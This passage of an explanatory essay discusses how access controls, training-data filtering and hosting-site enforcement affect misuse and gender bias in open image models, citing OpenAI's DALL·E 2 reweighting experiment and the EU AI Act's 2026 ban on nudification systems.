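With a gated download, users have to apply or accept conditions before they get the model. Meta offered the first LLaMA to approved researchers in early 2023, and copies soon circulated outside the programme. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce. A gate may still deter people who would misuse a model only if they could download it with one click, and an honest auditor has to do little more than fill in a form and wait.

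### When a safety filter adds gender bias

Filtering the training data may ease the conflict between open release and preventing misuse, but it can also worsen gender bias. A model that has never seen sexual images should be worse at making them. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a test in which OpenAI trained one version of a smaller image model on all the data and another on data without violent or sexual pictures. The filtered version produced less explicit content, but it also drew fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the original version drew mostly men and the filtered one almost only men.

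The filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggests that this is because the web shows women in sexualised contexts more often and because the filter itself may have been biased. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to 48% of their combined uses (0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94)). Such a small overall change probably can't explain the missing female executives by itself. The filter may have removed more women from some kinds of pictures than from others, or the model may have amplified the imbalance.

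OpenAI's remedy was to give more weight in training to the kinds of pictures that the filter had made scarce. It trained a classifier to tell whether a picture came from the original or the filtered data, and calculated:

weight = P(original | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the original data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. After this correction, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values, and the model's pictures looked much more like those of the unfiltered model. However, the correction restores the original bias rather than removing it.

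For DALL·E 3, OpenAI went further and loosened the filters. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* says that this reduced the bias against generating women, and that the company added other safeguards, such as having ChatGPT refuse some requests. That is a sensible trade-off for a closed system, but users of open models can switch such safeguards off. Developers of open models therefore have to rely more on strict filters, which increases the risk to gender balance.

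Even strict filtering of training data gives limited protection once a model's weights are public. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that filters can prevent much abuse, since fine-tuning can teach a model what its developer left out. An auditor should still ask what the developer filtered, and test the model on prompts about women and men in ordinary occupations before and after filtering.

Under vetted access, the weights stay with the company, so outsiders cannot make modified copies. But someone has to grant that access, and AlgorithmWatch's experience with X suggests that the companies with the most to hide may refuse. Vetted access therefore works best where the law requires it.

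### Acting against the variants

None of these approaches deals with the thousands of variants already online. Hawkins and colleagues want hosting sites to remove models of real people who haven't consented, ask uploaders for proof of consent, and ban repeat offenders. Kapoor and colleagues also support action against models made for this kind of abuse.

This looks like the best tradeoff available for gender, because auditors lose almost nothing. To measure how Stable Diffusion draws engineers, they need the base model, not a model of a particular actress. They may also need its popular general variants, because Luccioni and colleagues tested 11 other systems built from Stable Diffusion and found that they differed in diversity.

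Some evidence suggests that enforcement can work. Hawkins and colleagues found no variants built to produce photorealistic images of minors, which Civitai banned and said it actively blocked. Its rules on adults were weaker at the time of the study. They prohibited sexualised pictures of real people on the site but didn't clearly prohibit models that could make them. One user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" variants, so banning a few accounts might remove many of them. Determined users could still share files privately.

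Since December 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale, supply and use of AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new text and gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that general image systems also need adequate safeguards before they can go on the EU market. The rules therefore apply to closed services as well as downloadable systems.

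It is less clear how far the Act's bans apply to open weights. In the Swedish commentary *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, Alexandersson (2026) explains that the Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't cover banned systems. Someone who turns an open model into a tool for undressing people in images could therefore break the law. It is uncertain whether someone who only distributes general-purpose weights could also break it, which is the most important question for auditors who depend on those weights.

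A day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs more rules before it enforces its existing ones, and points to the Commission's unfinished investigation of Grok.
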